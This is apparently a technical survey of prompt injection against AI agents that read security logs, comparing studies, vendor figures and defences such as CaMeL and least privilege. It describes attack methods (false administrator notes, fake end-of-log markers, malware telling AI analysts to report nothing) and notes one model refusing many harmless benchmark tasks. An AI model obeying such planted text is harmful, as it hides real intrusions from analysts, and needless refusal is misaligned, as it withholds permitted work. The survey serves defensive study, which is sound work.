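| Direct override | *[order to disregard earlier instructions and call the record harmless]* | Order |
| Persona hijack | *[note in the name of a SOC administrator]* | Trusted speaker |
| Context manipulation | *[false end-of-log marker followed by a verdict]* | Section boundary |
| Obfuscated payload | *[similar order with a label that makes it look encoded]* | Order |

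The "obfuscated" text was ordinary English with a misleading label, so the model had nothing to decode. The attack never worked, but that is weak evidence about whether encoded text would work.

The experiment tested each class in four set-ups. In the first, the prompt contained the log fields with no protection. The second put each field in tags and included a warning to the model that the values were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords, and the fourth kept the tags and warning but restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of three permitted labels. With four classes, four set-ups and three tasks, there were 48 conditions.

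The study uses two measures. For the 120 malicious records in a condition,

suppression rate = (records that the model labels harmless) / 120

injection success rate = (outputs that show the effect the attacker wanted) / 120

For verdicts, the two are the same. Advice counts as an injection success if the model recommends no action or discourages the analyst from escalating the case. A summary counts if it accepts the injected instruction, omits the attack, or ends with a verdict of "harmless" that the record contradicts.

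These are the injection success rates without protection, followed by the rates with the fixed output form:

| Attack | Verdicts | Summaries | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated marker | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order with an encoding label | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct overrides changed no verdicts in any of the four set-ups, though with 120 records the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They did corrupt some of gpt-4o-mini's summaries and advice.

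False authority worked best on verdicts, and imitated markers worked best on summaries. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a summary leaves the model more to decide, including which evidence matters and what to omit, and that the model treats a false end-of-log marker as a sign that somebody has already decided. The scoring may have contributed, because a summary can count as a failure in more ways than a verdict can. But the broad definition of failure can't explain much of the 96% by itself, because the order with an encoding label corrupted no summaries under the same definition.

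The study does not report how often the model overlooks an attack when a record contains no injected text, but the records with the encoding label make up for this missing control. The model described the attack correctly in all 120 summaries of those records, so it evidently could recognise these attacks when nothing misled it.

The 80 harmless records were meant to catch a model that avoids suppression by calling everything malicious, but the paper gives no error rate for them. A defence could therefore look good in the results even if it gave analysts far too many false alarms.

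A monitor that searches whole summaries for statements that an entry is benign might catch more attacks than the paper suggests. For imitated markers in summaries, the paper reports an injection success rate of 96% and a suppression rate of 0%, and concludes that a monitor looking for explicit "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. Yet the one successful summary it prints states that the entry "has been classified as benign", which the scoring program evidently did not count as a label.

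### What the average hides

Without protection, the average injection success rate across all attacks and tasks was 26.6%. With the fixed output form, the strongest defence by this measure, it was 11.8%. The average for unprotected summaries shows how much such a figure can conceal:

(0.07 + 0.49 + 0.96 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.38

The average success rate is 38%, but one of the four attacks corrupted 115 of 120 summaries. The order with an encoding label lowers the average in every task, though an attacker who knew that it failed would not use it.

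A more useful figure for a defender takes the most successful attack on each of the three tasks and averages those rates. The calculation changes the ranking of the defences:

| Set-up | Average of all attacks | Average of the best attack on each task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.6% | 68% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 43% |
| Tags, a warning and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 26% |
| Tags, a warning and a fixed output form | 11.8% | 30% |

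The gap between the last two is too small to show which is better, but it casts doubt on the claim that the fixed form is strongest. An outsider may not know which task the model will perform. If they had to choose one wording for all three tasks, false authority and an imitated marker would work about equally well, since each succeeded about 50% of the time on average without protection.

Adding the fixed form to the tags and warning raised the share of verdicts suppressed by false-authority notes from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang explain that a restricted choice of labels tips the model towards the false authority. But they also say the program applied the restriction after the model had answered, which was too late to affect how the model weighed the evidence. Perhaps the program turned unclear answers into "harmless". If so, a SOC could avoid part of the problem by sending unclear answers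 to a person.

### Old results as a guide to new models

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple program that imitates a model's responses, using success rates based on earlier research. It predicted that, without protection, direct overrides would suppress 92% of verdicts, but the measured rate was zero. Averaged across the conditions for each task, its predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points.

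This is partly because developers had trained newer models to resist the attacks in that research. The study's own figures may now be out of date for the same reason, since gpt-4o-mini is several generations old. The results are therefore more useful for showing that wording and task matter than for predicting how often the attacks would work on a model in use at the end of 2026.

The logs were artificial too. Real log systems shorten and reformat fields, which can damage injected text or occasionally make it more convincing. The program built its records from a limited number of templates, so the 120 malicious records in each condition were less varied than 120 real attacks would be. The paper's margin of error of 7 to 9 points for the main rates is therefore probably too narrow.

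### LogInject

Two months later, Karanjai and colleagues reported much higher success rates with LogInject, a larger test of the same weakness. Its 12,847 log entries include 2,569 with injected text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information, or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models. Splitting the injected text across several records also evaded simple filters.

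LogInject's average of 83.4% is about three times Watchtower's 26.6%, but the two averages cover different things. Watchtower's includes two classes of attack that mostly or always failed. Its figure for imitated markers in summaries alone is 96%, higher than any figure in LogInject. LogInject also counts false alarms as successes, whereas Watchtower counts only outputs that play down a real attack. The two also used different models, and Watchtower's average depends entirely on gpt-4o-mini.

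The defences also reduced attack success by different proportions. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a more defensive prompt and output checks, and reported a 90.4% reduction that left 8.4% of attacks successful. Watchtower's strongest defence cut the average success rate by only 56%. One likely reason is that Watchtower never used its keyword filter and its fixed output form together.

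The 8.4% rate after defence may describe the most favourable case for the attacker, and the average after defence may be lower. A fall from the average of 83.4% to 8.4% would be a reduction of 89.9%, slightly less than the reported figure. A fall from 88.2%, the highest rate in the study, matches the reported reduction within rounding.

A third test found a much lower success rate. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* put injected text in a network security log and had a SOC assistant summarise it. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that the application searched for relevant records and added them to the model's context window. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine conditions.

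This average could hide as much variation as Watchtower's. If the runs were evenly spread, each combination of model and condition had 50 runs. The attack could have succeeded every time in seven combinations and almost never in the other 38, or about 16% of the time in each of the 45. An operator who uses one of those models would want to know how often the attack succeeded against that model.

| Test | What counted as success | Reported rate |
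|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Wrong verdict, misleading summary or bad advice | 26.6% on average without protection; from 0% to 96% by attack and task |
| LogInject | Concealment, false alarm, extracted information or hijacked output | 83.4% on average without protection |
| The blind sentinel | Confirmed breach of a SOC summariser | 16.1% over all conditions |
| LogJack | Agent runs the planted command exactly | From 0% to 86.2% by model |

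### Figures for recent models

Developers' own tests of newer models, such as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, show far lower attack success rates. The models that most ChatGPT users received in October did less well than Astra. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍), says that GPT-6 Sol, which serves paying users, scored 97.13% on resisting indirect prompt injection, and GPT-6 Luna, which serves free users, scored 95.80%.

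| OpenAI model | Share of indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

If the tests were the same, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, and only modestly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did according to the figure TechRepublic reported in August. Companies have a reason to choose cheaper models for log analysis, because large volumes of text make the price per token important, but they can't assume that a cheaper model resists prompt injection as well as the flagship.

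Attack success also varies with the type of connection. The security vendor NeuralTrust highlighted two scores from an earlier version of the GPT-5.6 system card, where 1.000 means that no attack succeeded. Sol scored 1.000 on connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls, which use tools defined by a developer. An agent that queries a log store through a company's own tools is closer to the function-call case.

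Anthropic's results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attack in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. In LogJack, the same model copied 8.8% of the planted commands. Calling a model robust therefore only describes its results on particular tests, and a SOC assistant may not resemble any of them.

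Claude Opus 5 did better, with attacks failing in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. On the Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The 0.2-point difference between them may be noise, so ranking models with such similar scores means little.

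None of these figures is for an agent that reads logs. Anthropic's summary of the safety tests for Opus 5 lists coding agents, computer use, influence operations and resistance to prompt injection, but doesn't mention telemetry separately. The results may carry over to logs if a model has learned to resist instructions in any tool output. But the AIOps and Watchtower results suggest that log analysis has its own weaknesses. An attacker can imitate a diagnosis or an administrator's note, and the damage may be a false statement, which a test of tool calls would not count. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since replaced the models in these comparisons, and their attack success rates may be lower.

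High scores can also reflect old tests. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness evaluations, meaning they scored too well for the tests to reveal further progress. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks by practising against other models. According to 鲍, OpenAI also used this method to produce its October figures. Those figures are therefore harder to achieve than scores on a fixed list of old attacks, but they come from an attacker that OpenAI built and also used in training.

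Models that are alert to prompt injection can also see attacks where there are none. According to 鲍's account, the October system card notes that more capable models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack. The test did not involve logs, but a similar error in operations could lead an agent to dismiss a genuine warning as an attacker's fake, which would help an intruder almost as much as a suppressed alert.

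### Why a low rate may not be low enough

An outsider can retry an attack with almost no effort. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, reaching that chance takes 1,000 attempts. At such low rates, a tenfold cut in the model's per-attempt failure rate offsets only about a tenfold increase in attempts.

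Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have had a 79% chance of at least one success, but in the test the success rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt. This is probably because the scenarios differed, with some attacks working almost immediately and others hardly ever. Even so, the rate after 200 attempts was more than four times the rate for a single attempt, and Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

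The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the Gray Swan results with more attempts. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's 2.0% rate within 15 attempts would grow to 13% within 100, and GPT-6 Astra's reported 8.5% would grow to 45%. The true figures are lower because scenarios differ, unless the attacker learns from each failure, which an outsider who writes to a log rarely can.

An injected record counts as an attempt only if a model reads it. A hundred such records in one context window may count as a single attempt, and the repetition could make the model more likely to detect the injection. But in an automated security operations center (SOC) that examines each alert separately, every request that triggers an alert may be a new attempt.

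Repeated attempts also help the defender. If the system flags each injected text with an independent probability of 5%, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of making 100 attempts without any flag (0.95<sup>100</sup>). A weak detector can therefore be useful against a persistent attacker, provided that somebody follows up on even a single flag, but it does little against one well-chosen text.

### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

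Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from their own experiments. In both Ghostjacking and Agentjacking, for example, researchers planted the false records themselves. Such tests prove that an attack route exists, but not that criminals use it.

Disclosures of product flaws are similar. PointGuard AI describes one in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. When a connection closed early, OpenClaw logged the user agent and request origin supplied by the caller, without shortening or cleaning them. Anyone who could reach the service could therefore write long passages of text into its log. If the owner later asked the agent to debug a problem, the agent might read that text and change its diagnosis. The developers fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. PointGuard AI presents it as a risk and reports no victims.

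EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had more serious potential effects. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites it as proof that indirect prompt injection can extract data without any action by the user. EchoLeak is good evidence that this was technically possible, but researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and reported no affected customers.

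There is less evidence of attempts by real attackers, and the best-known case involves a program file instead of a log. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware that contained a written instruction for any AI system analysing it to disregard its other instructions and report that it had found no malware. Someone had uploaded the file anonymously to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Check Point gave the text to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction.

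The sample appeared unfinished, so it may have been an experiment rather than part of a working campaign. Even so, it shows that a malware author had thought about AI analysts and tried to influence one. The sample used a direct override, the class of attack that suppressed no verdicts in Watchtower. Malware authors who read the research would be unlikely to use this method again.

Claims of confirmed harm are harder to assess. Cross reports an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. If the estimate is based on investigated breaches, organisations have already lost large sums to prompt injection of some kind. But a few expensive breaches could produce that average, so it doesn't show how many there were. The article's description attributes the figure to indirect attacks, while its text gives it for prompt injection in general, and neither mentions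 logs.

No public investigation appears to document a criminal harming an organisation through text injected into its telemetry. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an attack that works produces a closed alert or a reassuring summary, and neither prompts an investigation. If an agent takes a harmful action, the records show a permitted client making a permitted change, as they did in Ghostjacking. Investigators could trace the cause only if the company had kept both the text the model read and the model's answer.

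There are also reasons to think such attacks have been uncommon. Most of the operations agents in Zhao and colleagues' audit could only advise, so an attacker would have had to fool a person as well. Outsiders seldom know whether a company uses a model to read a particular log. Stolen passwords and unpatched software offer more predictable ways in. But as companies give agents more permissions, attackers less often need to fool a person, and as the major monitoring products come with an agent already connected, it becomes easier to guess that a model is reading the logs.

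## What defences can and cannot prevent

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads its security logs and can write a summary for an analyst, open a ticket or change a firewall rule. A stranger's text reaches the agent through one of the logs. The company can lower the chance that the model obeys the text by marking it, filtering it or choosing a model trained to resist it. It can also assume that the text will sometimes succeed, and use permissions and checks to limit what a misled agent can do.

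### Marking untrusted text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three ways to mark a document, each with a matching explanation in the system prompt:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
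- **Encoding** converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents that contained simple instructions to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed more than half of these instructions when it summarised unmarked documents. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its intended tasks, though GPT-4 could mostly still do them. Hines and colleagues advised against plain delimiters because an attacker can copy them.

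Datamarking suits prose better than logs because it replaces spaces with a marker, and a web address or DNS name has no spaces. Google's version avoids this problem by inserting a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), however, the marker works mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens. Datamarking was originally meant to help the model recognise where text came from. If the markers mostly garble the attacker's instructions instead, the protection depends on the attacker's wording and language.

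### Detectors and training

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for a security operations centre (SOC). A separate model call checks whether a log excerpt only describes a security event or also contains an instruction. Another call checks the main model's answer for private data.

A mid-sized open model recognised 50 of 200 malicious excerpts without the detector. When the detector was added, the system caught 189 and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median time per excerpt rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. Koutidis and colleagues took the malicious texts from public collections of jailbreak prompts and wrapped them in log formats, so most were openly harmful requests. The 94.5% catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the system would catch planted diagnoses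 like those in the AIOps study, which two commercial detectors missed entirely.

When this detector flags an excerpt, it returns a standard refusal, and the main model never sees the excerpt. If nobody else looks at it, the logged event goes unnoticed, which helps the attacker, so flagged records need to go to a person.

Training builds resistance to prompt injection into the model itself, as with the instruction hierarchy and StruQ, so applications that use the model need no extra calls or redesign. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) object that such training is expensive, that developers have to repeat it as attacks change, and that a company using another developer's model can't do it. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because that company still benefits when the developer trains the model.

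### Attackers who adapt

Most of these defences were first tested against fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against attackers who kept revising their text based on the results. Some attackers were programs that used gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and others were people, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Against a successor to StruQ and SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human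 participants collectively succeeded every time.

These attackers had more help than someone writing to a company's log would have. The search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the study deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The rates show that the defences guarantee no minimum level of protection, but they don't measure how often a stranger would get past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* still calls detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Willison is harsher in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), where he writes that vendors advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

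The study also explained that better training would have to generate new attacks against the current model as it learns. In image recognition, only this kind of training had given meaningful robustness, while training on a fixed set of attacks had failed. OpenAI's later work takes this approach, using an attacker model that learns by attacking the model being trained.

Newer models do resist more. In a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the rates ran from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran the same 949 fixed attacks on several generations of models with no outside protection:

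| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence for relying on the model to resist injection, since it resisted every attack and also did the most useful work. Other low attack success rates are harder to interpret. Flash Lite failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. Fable 5 refused about half of the harmless tasks in a separate count, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero success rate for attacks as immunity, since the attacks did not adapt to it.

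Model-side defences are also the only ones discussed here that can make the model's conclusions more reliable, as well as its actions, which matters a great deal for logs.

### Least privilege, approval and the lethal trifecta

The reason to limit what an agent can do is that nobody can prove how a model will treat the next text it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists even a precise definition of "separating instructions from data" as an open question. A permission, however, works the same way whether or not the model has understood what is going on.

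Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The company in the example could give its agent read access to one log store, permission to create tickets in an internal queue, and a firewall tool that can only add temporary blocks. An injected order to open a port would then fail, because the tool can't open ports. Writing "never open a port" in the prompt doesn't remove that ability from a tool that has it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in agents' rule files had no matching control in the software.

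Permissions are coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can therefore send stolen data in an ordinary-looking email.

Some useful actions are too risky to leave to the model, so the application asks a person to approve them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that this works at scale. Tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and a harmful command can look innocuous. Approval works best when requests are rare and show the exact change, such as "block 203.0.113.24 for one hour", beside the record that prompted it. The software should also tie each approval to that one change and count how often the agent uses it, so that the agent can't reuse the approval for something else.

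Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent's combined permissions allow data theft. An agent is exposed if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text from strangers
- a way to communicate with the outside

Willison notes that each tool may look safe alone, and that users create the dangerous combination when they connect tools from different suppliers. The log agent already has the first two properties, because logs mix strangers' text with internal addresses and sometimes passwords. It has the third if it can send data outside the company, for example through a ticket that emails a customer or a summary with a clickable link. If the company closes those channels, injected text can't make the agent send the data out.

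The test covers only data theft. In Ghostjacking, the agent changed DNS records, which required untrusted text and the ability to make changes, but no private data.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed a stricter design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using two models. One plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads that text.

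Suppose an analyst writes, "Find the address that is scanning our site and block it." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the analyst's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no logs. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
events  = read_blocked_requests(last="1 hour")
address = reader_model("Which address is scanning the site?",
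                       events, type=IPAddress)
add_block(address)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the log entries in the variable *events*, and the planning model never reads them.
3. The reader model examines the entries. It has no tools, and it can only return a value of the requested type, here an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Since *address* depends on *events*, it inherits the labels of *events*.
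5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Injected text in the log can't add a step to this program, because the program was complete before anyone opened the log. But it can still make the reader model return the wrong address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw in his earlier design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and text in the meeting notes replaces Bob's email address with the attacker's. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this by letting the system refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source, or ask the user first.

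Such a policy is awkward for firewall changes because almost every address worth blocking comes from an untrusted log, so a rule that refuses all of them would make the agent useless. The operator could avoid this by having ordinary code take the address from the connection data, where a visitor can't insert text, and label that field as trusted. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for every tool, which Willison regards as CaMeL's main burden.

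### What CaMeL costs

All the benchmarks show a loss in completed tasks, though its size varies with the model and the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In a third test on the same 97 tasks, with policies on and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, CaMeL completed 49.

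Switching the policies off recovers some of the lost work but gives up part of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model without policies, while every attack failed with them. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw hardly any attacks succeed without policies. The results probably differ because a fixed plan stops attacks that need an extra action, but only a policy can stop attacks that corrupt the data in an action already planned.

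Most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary work happened because it fixes its program before it sees any data, while in some tasks the next step depends on the previous result. Most investigations are like this. An agent diagnosing an outage chooses each query based on the previous answer, so log analysis is probably one of the harder jobs to fit into this design.

In return, security no longer depends much on the model. In the test with 949 attacks, CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's failure rate from 36.1% to 0.5%, which is close to the rate for newer models without CaMeL.

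### Successors in 2026

The remaining 0.5% came from systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent that got records from a database agent, summarised them and passed the summary to a messaging agent, with each agent running CaMeL. The messaging agent treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, including text that a stranger had planted in the database, and sent the data to an outside address. They call this boundary laundering. A company that has one agent read logs and another change the firewall could have the same problem, even if it has separated their permissions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL on the maintenance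 tasks.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the entire plan before it runs, where CaMeL checks one call at a time. They express rules in temporal logic, which can refer to later steps. One of their SOC rules is

**AG**(ticket created ⇒ **AF**(incident resolved ∨ incident escalated))

Here **AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". The rule rejects any plan that could open a ticket and then abandon it. When the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path and the planning model tries again. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules, along with seven faulty plans designed to break rules that CaMeL can't express. The checker caught all seven plans, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. This shows that the method can express rules that CaMeL can't, but it doesn't show how often the method would help.

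*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a graphical interface. It reports token use 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent, and failures when an attacker's page showed fake cookie banners. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of useful work for a newer system, Randori. If that result held for investigations, where a plan is hard to write in advance, it would remove the main objection to CaMeL.

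### Simpler design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The model turns a question into one of twenty stored queries, and the analyst reads the output |
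| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | A request for a summary can't end in a firewall change |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls read one item each and return a value of a fixed kind | An injected record can change its own label but no other |
| Dual LLM | A planner uses tools, and a reader without tools handles outside text | The planner passes on a finding without reading it |
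| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program fetches, filters and counts records |
| Context-minimization | The application removes text that later steps don't need | The model explains a result without seeing text the analyst pasted in earlier |

Map-reduce works well for alert sorting because a SOC can judge many alerts separately. It limits the damage from one injected record to one wrong label. But because the model processes each record alone, the system can't detect an attack made up of ten unremarkable records unless ordinary code combines the labels.

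### A closed list of actions for security alerts

The system by Koutidis and colleagues combines its detector with a narrow set of actions. The model can't write commands. It chooses from six "intents": block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. For each one it supplies an argument, such as an address or a process number. Ordinary software then makes three checks:

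1. The intent must be on the list.
2. The argument must have the right form. An address, for instance, must look like an address.
3. The finished command, which the software builds from a template, must use an approved program and contain no special shell characters.

An injected *[command to run the attacker's program]* has no way through, because no part of the model's answer becomes command syntax.

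The live test produced 41 proposed actions from 54 simulated alerts. In a password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals named the correct address, including for an alert that contained injected text. In a second scenario, the model proposed killing the wrong process, with an argument that the second check would have rejected. In the third, an intruder was using a valid account. The right response was to disable the account, but the model made four proposals to block an address instead.

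The paper counts that last case as contained because blocking an address is on the list, even though the intruder would have kept the account. A closed list prevents unlisted actions, but the model still chooses among the listed ones. The second check has a similar limit, because a customer's address and an attacker's are equally well formed. The test system also required a person to approve every action and carried none out, so the evidence covers only proposed actions.

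### The controls applied to one agent

The agent described at the start of this section can summarise, open tickets and change firewall rules, and each action can go wrong in a different way.

| Control | False summary or verdict | Private data leaves in a ticket | Harmful firewall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, detectors, training | Less likely, mainly if the text contains an order | Less likely | Less likely |
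| Least privilege | No effect | Blocked if tickets stay inside the company | Blocked, except for permitted kinds of change |
| Approval | No effect unless someone checks the record | Blocked if the reviewer notices | Blocked if the reviewer notices |
| CaMeL with policies | No effect on whether it is true | Blocked if the policy restricts who may read the data | Blocked if the address comes from an untrusted source |
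| Closed list of actions | No effect | Blocked if the ticket has no free text | New kinds of change blocked; wrong target still possible |

The two right-hand columns give good reason to limit the agent even if its model is excellent. A few simple restrictions, such as internal tickets, blocks that expire and a list of addresses the agent may never block, make most of the serious outcomes impossible or reduce them to brief nuisances. Marking and training also make human approval more realistic, because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the reviewer.

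The defences in the lower four rows offer almost no protection for summaries. AIOpsShield would help because it removes text written by strangers before the agent reads it, but only when the analysis doesn't need that text.

### Safe actions and true verdicts

A permission system decides whether to allow an action. It can look at the action, its arguments and where they came from:

decision = π(action, arguments, origins)

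Suppose two alerts each report a burst of failed logins, and a text field in each says the logins were a planned test. The statement is true in one alert, but in the other it is false and was written by an intruder. The model marks both alerts as benign, giving the same reason and citing the same field. The function π receives identical inputs, so it must make the same decision both times. If it allows both verdicts, the intruder goes undetected. If it refuses both, the model can never clear an alert based on anything an outsider could have written, which is a large part of the evidence in a SOC.

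When two explanations are equally plausible, defenders can decide between them using records the attacker can't write to, such as the security team's own calendar of tests. Better tracking of origins doesn't resolve the question.

CaMeL's guarantees have the same limit. Its fixed program may isolate the machine if the alert is real and close the case otherwise, and untrusted data may decide which branch it takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, since both branches were in the plan. That is reasonable for an agent that books travel, but choosing between the branches is the entire job of an agent that sorts alerts.

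Rules about complete plans help only a little more. Nikolaou and colleagues include a rule that a compromised machine must eventually be isolated, which catches a plan that omits the step. But the rule applies only after somebody has decided that the machine is compromised. The agent satisfies their ticket rule as soon as it resolves the incident, even if it does so by calling a real intrusion a false alarm.

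*The LLMbda Calculus* finds signs of the same limit on a general benchmark. In one of the few "successful" attacks left against several such systems, the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, as its task allowed, and the quotation included the text that the benchmark counted as a success. If a user asks what strangers have written, a truthful answer contains their words. The paper calls such cases the "semantic limit" of defences that track information flow.

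A model that only reads can still do harm if nobody checks its verdicts. A SOC buys an assistant so that nobody has to open the alerts it labels benign, which makes its verdict on those alerts final. The argument that such a model is fairly safe because people make the decisions was more convincing when people read most of the alerts.

### Evidence a person or program can check

The application can require the model to name the record and field behind each verdict. Ordinary code can then confirm that the field exists and show who could write to it. "Benign: planned test (source: username, typed by the visitor)" is much less reassuring than "Benign: planned test". Of the remedies against false facts that are easy to implement, this is probably the most useful, because it shows the analyst who could have written the evidence, which a fluent summary hides.

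Requiring a model to cite its sources has limits, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for a shopping assistant that cites product reviews. Citations support what the model says, but they don't reveal what it left out. They also take time to check, and attackers can write text knowing that the model may cite it. A quotation can be accurate even when the quoted statement is false, and a model may cite one field when a different field influenced it.

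The software must supply the label that identifies who wrote a field. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on the source stated in the tool output itself. Linking each result to the call that produced it fixed this flaw.

**Showing the raw record.** A company should keep the original record where the agent can't alter it, one click away from the verdict. The display should make invisible characters visible, since attackers can use them to hide text from a human reader. These measures only help if someone looks at the record, so analysts could recheck a random share of the benign verdicts. Random review is a reasonable way to discover a campaign but a poor way to stop a single break-in. If analysts recheck 5% of benign verdicts,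 they have a 64% chance of reviewing at least one of twenty suppressed alerts, but only a 5% chance if there is just one.

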